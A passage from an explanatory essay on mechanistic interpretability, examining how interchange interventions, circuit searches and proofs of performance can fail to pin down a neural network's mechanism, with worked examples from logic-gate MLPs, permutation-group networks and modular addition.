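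The explanation got the highest possible score on a network with random weights, which nobody would claim runs an algorithm for identifying indirect objects. This is the clearest case of a weak test, because researchers usually can't be sure that an explanation which passes is false. A score of 100% on a trained model, with an equally flexible map, is therefore no evidence that the model runs the algorithm. If several incompatible algorithms all scored 100%, that wouldn't be evidence of several mechanisms either.

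Flexible maps can also make it hard to tell which layer a variable is in. In a second experiment, a network with three hidden layers of 16 units each learned a version of the shapes task with vectors instead of shapes. With linear maps, IIA for the algorithm that compares both pairs fell substantially in the third layer, which suggests that its variables are easier to find in earlier layers. With non-linear maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. Even before the network was trained, IIA with the most complex map exceeded 80%.

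One algorithm copies the first vector into a variable and computes the answer from that in one step. It failed with every map, with IIA staying at about 50%. The network still held the information, since all 1.28 million sampled inputs produced different activations. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on 1,000 examples, its IIA on those examples was over 99%, but a map trained on 1.28 million didn't exceed 55% even on its training examples. They conclude that the map was probably too small to hold what the proof requires. In practice, how permissive the test is depends on the size of the map and on how much the algorithm requires it to encode.

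### Restricting the map

The theorem concerns the claim that *some* map makes the algorithm fit. A claim about one particular map is easier to reject, because the experimenter can fix the map and try new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing in the indirect object task, IIA on the new names was low. That result counts against the map they had learned, but it doesn't prove that the algorithm is absent, since another map might have worked on the new names.

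The proof does not work if only linear maps are allowed, because it has to place patterns of activations individually. But Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks do not always store information linearly, including findings that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. If a network stores a variable in a non-linear way, a linear map may miss it, and a correct explanation would then fail the test.

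The *non-linear representation dilemma* is that the test is uninformative without the restriction, but there is no principled rule for how much flexibility to allow. A similar problem arose earlier with *probes*, small models trained to read a variable from a network's activations. A complex probe may learn to compute the variable itself rather than find it in the network. Researchers proposed several remedies, such as measuring how much a probe can memorise or weighing its accuracy against its complexity, but never settled on one.

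With linear maps, IIA rose along with the model's own accuracy. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to favour the linear hypothesis, though they cannot justify the inference formally. The pattern is some evidence, because a score that rises only once the model has learned the task must reflect something that training produced. However, other algorithms for the same task might show the same rise. Linear maps also sometimes reached a higher IIA than the model's accuracy, so they may have been learning part of the task themselves. Running the same map on an untrained copy of the network would show how much of the score the map can produce by itself.

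They advise deciding case by case. Researchers should use linear maps if they have reason to believe the relevant variables are linear. Otherwise, they will have to trade accuracy against complexity.

### Inputs that always agree

A false explanation can pass even with a simple, fixed map if the test inputs don't vary enough. Consider a network that copies its inputs X₁ and X₂ into X₃ and X₄ respectively, then copies X₃ into its output, X₅. The output therefore depends only on X₁. Suppose the experimenter uses only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1).

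The proposed algorithm is a chain in which Y₁ determines Y₂ and Y₂ determines Y₃, each a copy of the one before. The map says that Y₁ stands for X₂, Y₂ for X₃ and Y₃ for X₅. This credits the wrong input, but no permitted test reveals the error:

- With no intervention, X₂, X₃ and X₅ are all 0 on the first input and all 1 on the second, as the chain predicts.
- If the experimenter sets X₃ to 1 on the input (0, 0), then X₂ stays at 0 and X₅ becomes 1. Setting Y₂ to 1 in the algorithm gives the matching values 0, 1, 1.
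- Setting X₃ to 0 on the input (1, 1) gives 1, 0, 0 in both.

On the new input (1, 0), the algorithm reads X₂ and predicts an output of 0, but the network outputs 1.

In network B, swapping single hidden units exposed the explanation that named the wrong unit. That doesn't work here because the mistake is about the inputs, and interventions on the intermediate units never distinguish the explanations. Similarly, an experimenter who tested a language model only on prompts that name the recipient first, like the one about Mary and John, could not tell whether the model discards the repeated name or always outputs the first name.

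One defence of the explanation is to state the conditions under which it holds. A network may learn a procedure that works on nearly all the inputs it meets and fails on a few contrived ones, and researchers still want to describe that procedure. On this view, "X₂ determines the output" is acceptable if its proponents add "whenever X₁ = X₂". The added condition makes every prediction correct, but the explanation still misdescribes the mechanism. On the input (1, 1), the network outputs 1 because X₁ is 1, while the explanation attributes this output to X₂.

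A more general reply is that testing an explanation on a finite set of inputs can't guarantee that it holds on the next one. If an explanation passes on n inputs, we can number those inputs from 1 to n and build a second network that receives the number as an extra input. This network ignores the number if it is n or less, and otherwise adds 1 to all its results. The explanation fits the second network on every tested input but fails on input n + 1. Every method of explanation therefore needs some assumption about untested inputs, so failure to generalise is not specific to interchange interventions.

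That is right about prediction, but it doesn't answer the complaint about mechanism. In the example, the experimenter can also fix the problem easily by varying X₁ and X₂ separately. This is harder in a language model, where researchers may not know which features of their prompts always occur together.

### A theorem about redundant circuits

The results so far concern false explanations that pass the tests. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue for the other possibility, that one model contains several circuits for the same task. They report finding such circuits in experiments on GPT-2 and offer a theorem to explain why these should exist.

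The theorem treats the model's output scores as a sum. Each connection e makes a contribution J_e(x) to the scores on prompt x, and a circuit's effect is the total of the contributions from its connections. Suppose two sets of connections, E_A and E_B, share few members, and their totals nearly match on every prompt:

$$\max_{x}\Big\|\sum_{e\in E_A}J_e(x)-\sum_{e\in E_B}J_e(x)\Big\|_\infty\le\delta$$

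The bars denote the largest difference in any output score. Suppose also that the full model's preferred answer always leads the runner-up by at least γ, and that running either circuit alone moves each score by at most δ from its value in the full model, where δ < γ/2. Then both circuits give the same answers as the full model, because the leading score can fall by at most δ and any other can rise by at most δ, so the lead is at least γ − 2δ > 0.

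The theorem's conclusion is correct, but its premises assume nearly all of it. The theorem assumes that two sets with little overlap make matching contributions, and that each set reproduces the full model's scores. The question at issue is whether a real model contains two such sets. In the two-unit example, Network A satisfies the premise about matching contributions because h₁ and h₂ contribute equally, but Network B does not because h₂ contributes nothing. The theorem can't be used to tell which of these networks a trained model resembles.

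Chen, Jin and colleagues try to supply the missing premise with a counting argument. They divide the space of possible total contributions into small cells of width δ. If there are more circuits of a given size than cells, at least two circuits must share a cell and so have nearly equal totals. If there are enough circuits per cell, some pair sharing a cell will also overlap little.

The argument requires an enormous number of circuits because each output score on each prompt adds a dimension to the space, which at least doubles the number of cells. The proof uses one connection for each attention head and one for the other main component in each layer. GPT-2 small therefore has 12 × 13 = 156 connections and at most 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. With two scores per prompt, one for each name, 78 prompts already give at least 2¹⁵⁶ cells, so the argument no longer guarantees that any two circuits share one.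 Dividing the model more finely, for example into the roughly 32,000 connections that automated searches prune, would allow more prompts. The proof does not include a check of the condition on a real model.

A second gap is that two circuits in the same cell are close to each other but not necessarily to the full model. Both might contribute almost nothing, or push the answer in the same wrong direction. The proof therefore requires a separate assumption that both stay close to the full model's scores, which counting circuits does not support.

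Treating contributions as additive is also an approximation. The proof leaves out the normalisation steps that rescale activations between layers, and it assumes that contributions stay roughly constant when connections are removed. That assumption is plausible for small changes, but isolating a sparse circuit removes most of the network. Even where contributions do add up, two disjoint sets that each suffice may be parts of one mechanism, as with the neurons in Yavuz's experiments.

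### What proofs leave to experiment

A proof can show that a test is too permissive by giving a single false explanation that passes. The conclusion holds for every network that meets the proof's assumptions, so knowing that unrestricted maps are uninformative doesn't require examining a particular model.

For the same reason, such a proof cannot determine how many mechanisms a given network has. The theorem of Sutter and colleagues applies to both network A and network B, which researchers can tell apart only by ablating or swapping single units. They can try only a sample of such interventions in a language model, but in a very small network they can run every input and check every candidate explanation. The result is then as conclusive as a proof, though only for that network and the interventions they allowed.

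## Small networks in which every candidate explanation was checked

A network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output has 6 + 9 + 3 = 18 connections. A circuit either includes or omits each connection, so there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible circuits, and a computer can test them all. If both inputs are bits, it can test each circuit on all four input combinations. Researchers can then be sure that they have missed no circuit and that none passed only because of which inputs they sampled.

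Méloux and colleagues used very small networks to count how many explanations meet the field's usual criteria. They trained multilayer perceptrons, in which each neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer, to compute logic gates. Their main example is XOR. An explanation must state which sequence of logic gates the network implements and where each gate is in the network.

### Four searches in one network

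They followed both of the field's approaches, starting from a circuit and starting from an algorithm. Each approach has two steps, and several candidates can pass at either step. For one network that had learned XOR, the results were:

| Search | What varies | What a candidate has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits | Which parts of the network to keep | Reproduce the behaviour with everything else deleted | 85 perfect circuits |
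| Interpretations | Which gate each neuron of a given circuit computes | Agree consistently with the neurons' activations | 535.8 per circuit on average |
| Algorithms | Which sequence of gates to look for | Fit the network under some mapping | Only two tried |
| Mappings | Which neurons stand for each variable of the algorithm | Reach an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% | 159 perfect minimal mappings for the two algorithms together |

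Multiplying the first two rows gives about 45,500 combinations of a circuit and an interpretation for a network that computes a single gate. A mapping is minimal if it uses no more neurons than it needs.

The 159 mappings are a lower bound on what a broader search would find, because this one covered only two algorithms and there are many ways to compute XOR. One can check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or check for the pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) separately. Comparing 45,500 with 159 therefore doesn't show that interchange interventions remove more than 99% of the explanations.

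### Several readings of the same neurons

A hypothetical circuit shows how one set of neurons can have several interpretations. Two of its neurons, u and v, have these activations, and later layers turn them into the output:

| x₁ | x₂ | u | v | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

To describe u as a logic gate, a researcher has to choose a cut-off and treat every activation above it as 1. With a cut-off of 0.15, u computes "x₁ or x₂". At 0.45 it copies x₁, and at 0.75 it computes "x₁ and x₂". The unit v computes the same gates as u at 0.15 and 0.75, but copies x₂ at 0.45. Each unit therefore has three possible descriptions, which makes nine combinations.

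Six of these are inconsistent. If u is "x₁ or x₂" and v is a copy of x₂, for example, the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 1) both turn u and v into 1s, but the circuit gives different outputs for them. No logic gate could do that. The other three combinations fit all four inputs:

- u copies x₁, v copies x₂, and later layers compute the XOR.
- u is "or", v is "and", and the output is 1 when u is 1 and v is 0.
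- u is "and", v is "or", and the output is 1 when v is 1 and u is 0.

No ordinary run can distinguish these three different algorithms, but two interchange interventions on u can. Both use the base input (1, 1) and leave v at its activation of 0.9.

| Interpretation | Predicted output with u from (1, 0) | Predicted output with u from (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| u copies x₁, v copies x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| u is "or", v is "and" | 0 | 0 |
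| u is "and", v is "or" | 1 | 1 |

At most one of the three interpretations predicts both outputs correctly, whatever the later layers do with these new pairs of activations. If the first output is 1 and the second is 0, all three are wrong.

Méloux and colleagues tested interpretations for *mapping consistency*, which means that the algorithm's values correspond to the network's computations. They used interventions only in the searches that start from an algorithm, so they found the average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit without swapping any activations. Many of those interpretations might fail after a few swaps, so this count gives more reason to suspect weak tests than the other two.

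### What 85 perfect circuits could mean

The experimenters tested the circuits differently, running each one with the rest of the network deleted and comparing its output with the intended behaviour. A match shows that the circuit is sufficient for that behaviour, but not whether the intact network needs the circuit or what the deleted parts would do without it.

A network with a single mechanism can contain many sufficient circuits. In network B, the earlier example in which the output depends only on h₁, both {h₁} and {h₁, h₂} pass, because keeping an idle unit doesn't change the output. Each further idle unit doubles the number of circuits that pass. With seven idle units in all, network B would have 2⁷ = 128 perfect circuits, more than the 85 in the XOR network, but still only one mechanism. Network A, where either unit is enough, has more mechanisms than network B but only three perfect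 circuits: {h₁}, {h₂} and {h₁, h₂}.

Researchers can remove this kind of duplication by discarding every circuit that contains a smaller perfect one. This leaves only {h₁} in network B, however many idle units it has, but both {h₁} and {h₂} in network A. Idle parts are unlikely to account for all the circuits in trained networks, since a later replication on XOR found two perfect circuits, neither of which contained the other.

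Such pairs are not enough to show that a network has two mechanisms. The circuits may share all but one of their connections, in which case the network has one mechanism with an interchangeable part. Each circuit may also contribute only part of a sum, as the neurons did in Yavuz's experiments. To show two mechanisms, as in network A, researchers would also have to check that the behaviour disappears when both circuits are removed.

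The 159 mappings passed a more demanding test, but it is no easier to work out how many distinct mechanisms they represent. Suppose one neuron holds an intermediate result and passes it unchanged to a neuron in the next layer, and nothing else carries it. Interchange interventions on either neuron have the same effect, so both qualify as the place where the result is stored. Méloux and colleagues would count these two perfect minimal mappings as incompatible explanations, even though they mark successive points on one path.

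The mapping test can also undercount. In network A, only the two units together reach an IIA of 100%, while in network B, h₁ reaches it alone. A search for perfect minimal mappings would therefore find one mapping in each network and miss the spare copy in A.

The figures 85 and 159 do not favour either reading. The experiment does show that the usual criteria fail to single out an explanation even when researchers check every candidate on every input, which rules out an incomplete search as the cause.

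### Width, task and training

More explanations passed in wider networks. As Méloux and colleagues increased the width, the median of one count rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median of another rose from 8 to 3,700.

Much of this growth may come from the number of candidates. A network with two inputs, two hidden layers and one output has 10 connections and 1,024 possible circuits if each hidden layer has two neurons, but 28 connections and about 268 million possible circuits if each has four. The number of circuits that pass could therefore rise enormously even if the proportion falls. A wider network also has more room for both idle neurons and real duplicates, and a plain count combines their effects. Counting only sufficient circuits that share no hidden neurons would be more informative, because idle neurons would not inflate the count.

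When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several gates at once, the number of explanations fell. The drop is consistent with both readings. The network may contain fewer duplicate mechanisms because computing more gates leaves it less spare capacity. Alternatively, the test becomes harder if a circuit has to reproduce every gate. Random guessing would get all four bits right for one gate once in 16 attempts, but all twelve bits for three gates only once in 4,096. An experimenter could separate these reasons by searching a network trained on several gates for circuits that reproduce just one of them. The test would then be as easy as it is for a network trained on one gate, so any remaining drop would have to come from the network.

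They also varied the noise in training and the level of error at which training stopped, but neither change eliminated the problem. It also occurred on a more realistic task, where a network trained on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, yielded 3,209 circuits. An exhaustive search of all the connections in such a network is impossible, since connecting an image's 784 pixels to only three neurons takes 2,352 connections. The 3,209 circuits must therefore come from a restricted set of candidates, and the full number could be much larger.

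*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a 2026 workshop study from the machine-learning conference ICLR, examines when these equivalent circuits arise. It also uses small multilayer perceptrons trained on Boolean tasks, and it varies their architecture and training. Larger hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits, as Méloux and colleagues also found.

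Methods that make a network sparser correlated only weakly with uniqueness. The study tried L1 regularisation, which penalises the size of the weights and pushes many of them to zero, and orthogonalisation, which pushes neurons towards responding to different things. A sparse network need not have a single, easily identified circuit, because a circuit can include or omit a zero-weight connection with no effect. Unless researchers exclude such connections from the count, sparsity could even increase the number of perfect circuits while it simplifies the mechanism.

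The strongest finding is that as the task became simpler, the networks collapsed to one causal pathway from input to output and their circuits became increasingly redundant. A high count of circuits can therefore occur with a single mechanism, much as in network B with its idle units. The finding also fits the fall that Méloux and colleagues saw with several gates, if several gates count as a more complex task.

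### Adding tests to one network

Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses, including stricter criteria. *Which Circuit is it?*, a 2026 series of posts on the forum LessWrong, adds such criteria one at a time to see which explanations still pass. The experimenters trained networks with two hidden layers of two to four neurons each to compute logic gates, then enumerated the possible circuits.

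The replication that found two perfect circuits, neither containing the other, used a network trained on XOR. Several sets of neurons gave correct answers on all four inputs, and each set had several perfect versions that kept different connections. Choosing the version with the fewest connections didn't identify a single circuit, because several versions could tie for the fewest. The experimenters therefore postponed the question of connections and compared sets of neurons, using the most complete version of each. Two sets, numbered 34 and 44, ranked highest.

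#### Inputs and outputs

The first tests treated the circuit as a black box. The network's raw output is a score, and any score above zero counts as a 1. Two circuits can therefore give the same answers with different scores, just as two language models can choose the same next word but assign it different probabilities. Comparing scores, or trying more inputs, might reveal a difference that doesn't show in the four answers.

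Adding noise to the inputs made every circuit's outputs differ somewhat from the full network's, but it didn't clearly separate the top two circuits. Circuit 44 appeared to follow the full network's scores more closely on the input (0, 0), while circuit 34 had a higher share of matching answers. Stretching the inputs, for example from (0, 1) to (0, 10), didn't clearly show which was better either.

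Circuits differed more in a second network, trained with almost no noise, but their ranking depended on the test. Circuit 44 handled noise better than circuit 47 but did worse on stretched inputs. Under certain kinds of noise, some circuits followed the correct XOR rule better than the full network did.

This is a reason for caution about adding unusual inputs in general. Training on four clean inputs determines the network's answers only for those inputs, and its behaviour elsewhere is largely accidental. A circuit that reproduces this accidental behaviour is not necessarily closer to the mechanism. A circuit that diverges from the network under noise may also still be right about how the network handles clean inputs, since the full network may compensate for the noise through pathways that the isolated circuit lacks.

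#### Overwriting single neurons

Next, the experimenters set a neuron that the circuit shared with the full network to the same new value in both, and compared how the outputs changed. With values from the neuron's normal range, circuit 34 matched the full network's changes slightly better than circuit 44 did.

Most circuits passed when the interventions used extreme values. The experimenters attribute this to the activation function, tanh, which is steep near zero but flattens out towards −1 and 1. Suppose a later neuron computes tanh(a + b) in the full network, and a circuit wrongly leaves out b, which is 0.5. When a is 0.2, the neuron outputs tanh(0.7) ≈ 0.60 in the full network and tanh(0.2) ≈ 0.20 in the circuit, so the omission is obvious. If the experimenter sets a to 10, both outputs round to 1.00000000, so the test doesn't reveal that b is missing.

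They also overwrote neurons outside the circuit, which shouldn't matter if the circuit is the whole explanation. Normal values had little effect and both leading circuits passed, but every circuit failed when the values were extreme. The series interprets this as a sign that circuits are not fully isolated from the rest of the network. That may be true, but we should expect almost any circuit to fail this test, because a neuron with a tiny weight, which normally contributes next to nothing, can become decisive when set to a hundred times its usual value.

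The extreme interventions could not rank the candidates, because nearly everything passed inside the circuit and nothing passed outside it. The series averages all four conditions and puts circuit 34 ahead, but that advantage comes from the normal interventions inside the circuit, where the gap was small.

#### Transplanting the whole circuit

The fourth post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, treats the circuit as a single part and everything outside it as the environment. The experimenters ran the network on one input, which they call clean, and on another, which they call corrupted. They then moved activations between the two runs in four ways:

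| Test | Starting run | What the experimenter overwrites | The circuit does well if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Corrupted | The circuit, with clean activations | The clean output returns |
| Necessity | Clean | The circuit, with corrupted activations | The clean output disappears |
| Completeness | Corrupted | The environment, with clean activations | The clean output does not return |
| Independence | Clean | The environment, with corrupted activations | The clean output remains |

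Here, a circuit is incomplete if the environment can produce the behaviour without it. This is a narrower sense of "completeness" than Wang and colleagues use.

Several circuits scored perfectly on sufficiency, and several scored perfectly on necessity. Circuit 34 scored higher than every other circuit on both completeness and independence.

These tests disagree even though sufficiency and independence both combine a clean circuit with a corrupted environment, and necessity and completeness both combine a corrupted circuit with a clean environment. A likely reason is that the experimenter fixes only one side and the network recalculates the other. Suppose an excluded neuron e in the first layer feeds a neuron g in the circuit's second layer. In the sufficiency test, the experimenter gives g its activation from the clean run, which already includes e's clean contribution, so the test doesn't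 reveal the circuit's reliance on e. In the independence test, the experimenter corrupts e and lets g recalculate, so any reliance on e shows up in the output.

If this is why circuit 44 fell behind, the earlier tie was due to a weak test. Circuit 44 gave perfect answers with everything else deleted, but in the running network its neurons would not be computing XOR on their own. Deletion sets e to zero, which might be harmless, while a transplant gives e a value from a different input.

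Completeness favours a circuit that contains all the alternative mechanisms, so circuit 34's success doesn't show that the network has only one. In network A, the circuit {h₁} scores lower on completeness because, when the clean input is 1 and the corrupted input is 0, a clean h₂ can restore the output to 1. The circuit {h₁, h₂} leaves nothing outside it that could do this. A researcher who ranked circuits by completeness would choose the pair and might overlook that either unit can do the job alone. Testing whether circuit 34 also contains alternatives would require removing parts of it and checking whether separate portions still compute XOR.

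The scores are also coarse. Four inputs give twelve ordered pairs of different inputs, and the clean and corrupted inputs have different correct outputs in only eight of them. With so few informative pairs, candidate explanations can easily get the same score. This is also only one toy network, described in forum posts, so it is a poor guide to how often the same tests would single out one set of neurons in other networks.

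### The ties that remained

After choosing the neurons, the experimenters returned to the connections and scored the leading versions of circuit 34, which keep the same neurons but different connections. All of these versions had the same scores on all four tests, though some did not contain one another. Stricter testing had reduced several sets of neurons to one, but it did not reduce the number of candidate sets of connections.

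*Comparing Across Possible Worlds* suggests that methods based on activations may have reached their limit, and announces a move to studying the weights. A simpler possibility is that the tie between the versions of circuit 34 follows from the design of the test. If a transplant overwrites whole neurons, its result depends on which neurons the circuit contains and not on which connections it keeps, so every version would undergo the same interventions. Finer interventions on activations already exist, such as the procedure of Conmy and colleagues, which works on one connection at a time.

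A tie between two perfect versions, one that omits connection p and one that omits connection q, could have three explanations. Both connections may have weights too small to affect the answer, in which case the versions describe the same mechanism and differ only in irrelevant details. Or p and q may be substitutes, either of which is enough, as with the units of network A. Or the intact network may use only p, and q may suffice in the isolated circuit because deleting everything else has changed the sums that later neurons receive.

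Deleting p and q together distinguishes idle connections from the other cases. If the circuit still computes XOR on all four inputs, it needs neither connection. If it fails, at least one of them is needed. In a network this small, the test requires no new run, because the exhaustive list already includes the circuit without p and q and shows whether it is perfect. The same check would work on the 85 circuits that Méloux and colleagues found.

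If removing both p and q makes the circuit fail, the experimenter has to test the intact network to tell the remaining cases apart. The experimenter can replace the signal along p alone, then q alone, then both, with signals from another input to see whether q plays any part while the rest of the network is running. If replacing p alone changes the output as much as replacing both, and replacing q alone changes nothing, then q works only when the circuit is isolated from the rest of the network. If the output changes only when the experimenter replaces both, then either connection can do the other's job in the intact network.

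## Networks whose mechanism was built in or later settled

When an explanation of a trained network passes a test, researchers usually don't know whether the explanation is true, so they can't tell a good test from a lenient one. If they already know the network's mechanism, they can test explanations they know are false and count how many pass. The result depends on which false explanations they choose, since those that are nearly right are harder to reject. They can also check how often the test rejects a true explanation.

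Researchers can know a network's mechanism because they built it in. They may also work out the mechanism of a small trained network, as they did for networks that learned to combine permutations, but this knowledge is less secure.

### Two algorithms for combining permutations

A *group* is a set with a rule for combining any two members into a third. One member leaves every member it is combined with unchanged, and every member has an inverse that undoes it. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects form a group called S₅, where combining two members means carrying out one after the other. Three teams trained the same kind of small network to combine two rearrangements, x and y. The network scores each of the 120 possible results. Each neuron in its one hidden layer adds a learned value for x to a learned value for y, then applies ReLU, which outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

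*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that the network uses a *representation*, which gives each rearrangement a matrix so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining rearrangements. In this account, the network multiplies the matrices for x and y. It then scores each candidate z by multiplying the product by the inverse of z's matrix and summing the diagonal entries. This sum, the *trace*, is largest for the identity matrix, which results when z is correct.

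In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same kind of network and proposed instead that it uses *cosets*, which are sets such as "all rearrangements that move the object in place 1 to place 2". In their account, the network determines which of these sets contain the result, and together those sets identify it.

Rearrangements of three objects are enough to show both algorithms. Let y swap the objects in places 2 and 3, and let x swap those in places 1 and 2. Applying y and then x moves the object in place 1 to place 2, the one in place 2 to place 3, and the one in place 3 to place 1.

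The representation algorithm can be illustrated by placing the three places at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Each swap is then a reflection, and the two reflections together make a 120° rotation. A rotation by an angle θ has trace 2 cos θ, and a reflection has trace 0.

The coset algorithm can test, for example, whether the object in place 1 ends up in place 2. The network compares the place where y puts this object with the place from which x moves an object to place 2. Here both are place 1, so the object does end up in place 2. A neuron can compare the places by assigning places 1, 2 and 3 the values 1, 0 and −1 and subtracting one value from the other. If the places differ, either this neuron or a partner with the signs reversed is positive. In an idealised version, each candidate's score is the number of moves it shares with the result.

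| Candidate | Representation score | Coset score |
|---|---|---|
| 1→2, 2→3, 3→1 (correct) | 2 | 3 |
| Each of the three swaps | 0 | 1 |
| No change | −1 | 0 |
| 1→3, 3→2, 2→1 | −1 | 0 |

The coset score is always 1 higher. Adding the same amount to every score changes neither the answer nor the output probabilities, so even testing every possible input could not distinguish the two algorithms by their outputs. Stander and colleagues make a similar point about S₅, where counting shared cosets gives scores that correlate with the traces.

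### The evidence on each side

Chughtai and colleagues found that two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in an S₅ network's scores. One, called "standard", uses 4 × 4 matrices. The other, "sign", records only whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps. The same two representations also explained nearly all the variation in the network's input weights. When the researchers ablated the part of the hidden activations that matched the standard matrix of the combined rearrangement, the network's error rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Ablating the parts that matched x or y alone did not raise it.

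Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆, the groups of rearrangements of five and six objects. For over 99% of neurons, sorting the rearrangements into cosets reduced the variation in the neuron's input values, usually to almost nothing. Removing the neurons without this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks. The researchers found no sign of matrix multiplication except for the sign representation, whose matrices are single numbers. They argued that most of the earlier evidence fitted cosets equally well, and that the representation algorithm didn't predict the coset pattern.

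They also tested their account with interventions, and every prediction was correct. For example, the algorithm works only if matching values for x and y cancel out, so reversing the sign of one set of values should ruin the network's performance, while reversing both should not.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then repeated the interventions on networks that add modulo 53, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 53. The numbers 0 to 52 also form a group under this addition, but because 53 is prime, the group contains no smaller groups that could supply useful cosets. The coset explanation must therefore be false for these networks.

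| Intervention | Accuracy on S₅ | Accuracy modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the input weights for x and y | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of the values for x only | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign for both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with an average of +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

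All the effects are in the same direction, so the false explanation passed every test. Stander and colleagues had considered the drop in error with the absolute value especially strong evidence, since the representation algorithm didn't predict it. But ReLU(s) equals s/2 plus |s|/2, and Wu and colleagues show that in their account of the S₅ networks the s/2 terms cancel across neurons, so switching to the absolute value only doubles the remaining signal. Exchanging the input weights is even less informative, because it should break any network that has learned different weights for its two inputs.

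This control shows that these interventions would probably have given the same results whether or not the coset account was true for S₅, but it doesn't show that the account is false.

### The unified account and proofs of performance

Wu and colleagues found structure that both earlier teams had missed. In the triangle example, draw an arrow from the centre to each corner. Each of the six matrices only permutes the three arrows. In the account of Wu and colleagues, there is a neuron for every pair of arrows p and q, and together they compute

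$$\text{score}(z)=-\sum_{p,q}\big(p\cdot\rho(z)\,q\big)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big[\,d\cdot\rho(x)^{-1}p-d\cdot\rho(y)\,q\,\big]$$

Here ρ(x) is the matrix for x, and d is a direction that all the neurons share. The bracket compares the height along d of the corner that x moves to p with the height of the corner that y moves q to. If x and y together move q to p, these are the same corner and the neuron outputs 0. This is the coset comparison. If d is parallel to one side of the triangle, the heights of the three corners are proportional to 1, 0 and −1. When the neuron's output is positive, it lowers the score of every z that moves q to p.

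The formula supplies what each earlier account lacked. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how ReLU neurons combine the two matrices. Stander and colleagues had not specified which values the neurons assign to each coset or exactly how the neurons affect the scores. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's input weights have the form in their formula if and only if the weights fit both earlier descriptions.

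Their account also explains why networks learn the standard representation much more often than another representation with matrices of the same size. The standard representation of S₅ permutes a set of 5 arrows, so it needs 25 neurons, while the other needs at least 10 arrows and 100 neurons.

To check the explanation, they turned it into a *proof of performance*, a guarantee that the network answers at least a certain share of inputs correctly:

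1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate by how much the right answer leads every other answer in the idealised network.
3. Calculate a limit on how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones.
4. Count an input as proved if the lead is larger than the limit, because the real network must then also be right.

A false explanation can make the guarantee weak but not false. Running all 14,400 inputs would give the exact accuracy without any explanation, so the proof supports the explanation only if it is faster than that. The formula makes a faster proof possible because its lead is the same for every input, so step 2 needs only one run of the idealised network.

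Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅. Running every input took 2.20 seconds per network on average and showed that all the networks were fully accurate. Using their own explanation to compute a lower bound on accuracy took 0.75 seconds and gave an average bound of 50.4%. The coset explanation gave a bound of 0% for every network.

The guarantee averaged 50.4% because it was near 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the others. Inspection showed that 45 networks didn't fit the explanation, either because their neurons didn't share one direction d or because some pairs of arrows had no neuron. The average guarantee for the other 55 was 91.7%. The proof revealed where the explanation was incomplete, which the interventions had failed to do.

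A guarantee of 0% doesn't refute the coset account, however, because turning an informal explanation into a proof requires worst-case assumptions about whatever the explanation leaves unspecified. Wu and colleagues concede that their assumptions may have been too pessimistic. They see interventions and proofs as complementary. An intervention can give strong evidence against an explanation but only weak evidence for it. A tight guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, while a poor one is little evidence either way.

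I read the dispute as evidence that the tests were weak. If these networks had separate coset and representation mechanisms, different neurons should have carried them out, or one mechanism should at least have kept working without the other. Instead, both teams had described real properties of the same neurons, and their tests could not show that either description was incomplete. This conclusion is firmest for the roughly half of the networks that fit the unified account.

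The networks may still contain some redundancy. The sign representation can't produce the behaviour alone, since it only narrows 120 candidates to 60. But some of the 50 S₅ networks in another experiment by Chughtai and colleagues learned more than two representations, and any representation that gives every rearrangement a different matrix is in principle enough to produce the behaviour. Ablating a network's representations one at a time, then together, would show whether any are redundant.

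### The clock and the pizza

Addition on a clock face is also a group operation. For this operation, the representation algorithm is one that researchers had already found in a trained transformer. Zhong, Liu and colleagues call it the clock in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), and show that similar networks often use a different algorithm, the pizza.

On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. Both algorithms place each number n on a circle at an angle of 30n°, so 9 is at 270°, the point (0, −1), and 5 is at 150°, the point (−0.87, 0.5).

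The clock adds the angles. 270° + 150° = 420°, which is the same as 60°, the position of 2. The network does this by multiplying coordinates:

- cos 420° = cos 270° cos 150° − sin 270° sin 150° = 0.5
- sin 420° = sin 270° cos 150° + cos 270° sin 150° = 0.87

The score for a candidate c is the cosine of the angle between c and this point. The score is 1 for c = 2 and 0.87 for its neighbours, c = 1 and c = 3.

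The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. Their midpoint is (−0.43, −0.25), at an angle of 210° and half a radius from the centre. All pairs that add up to 2 have their midpoints on the line through the centre at 30° and 210°. Doubling either angle gives 60°, the position of 2. The network can approximate this doubling with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. For this sum, the approximation gives the point (0.18, 0.35), at about 63°, which is closest to the position of 2.

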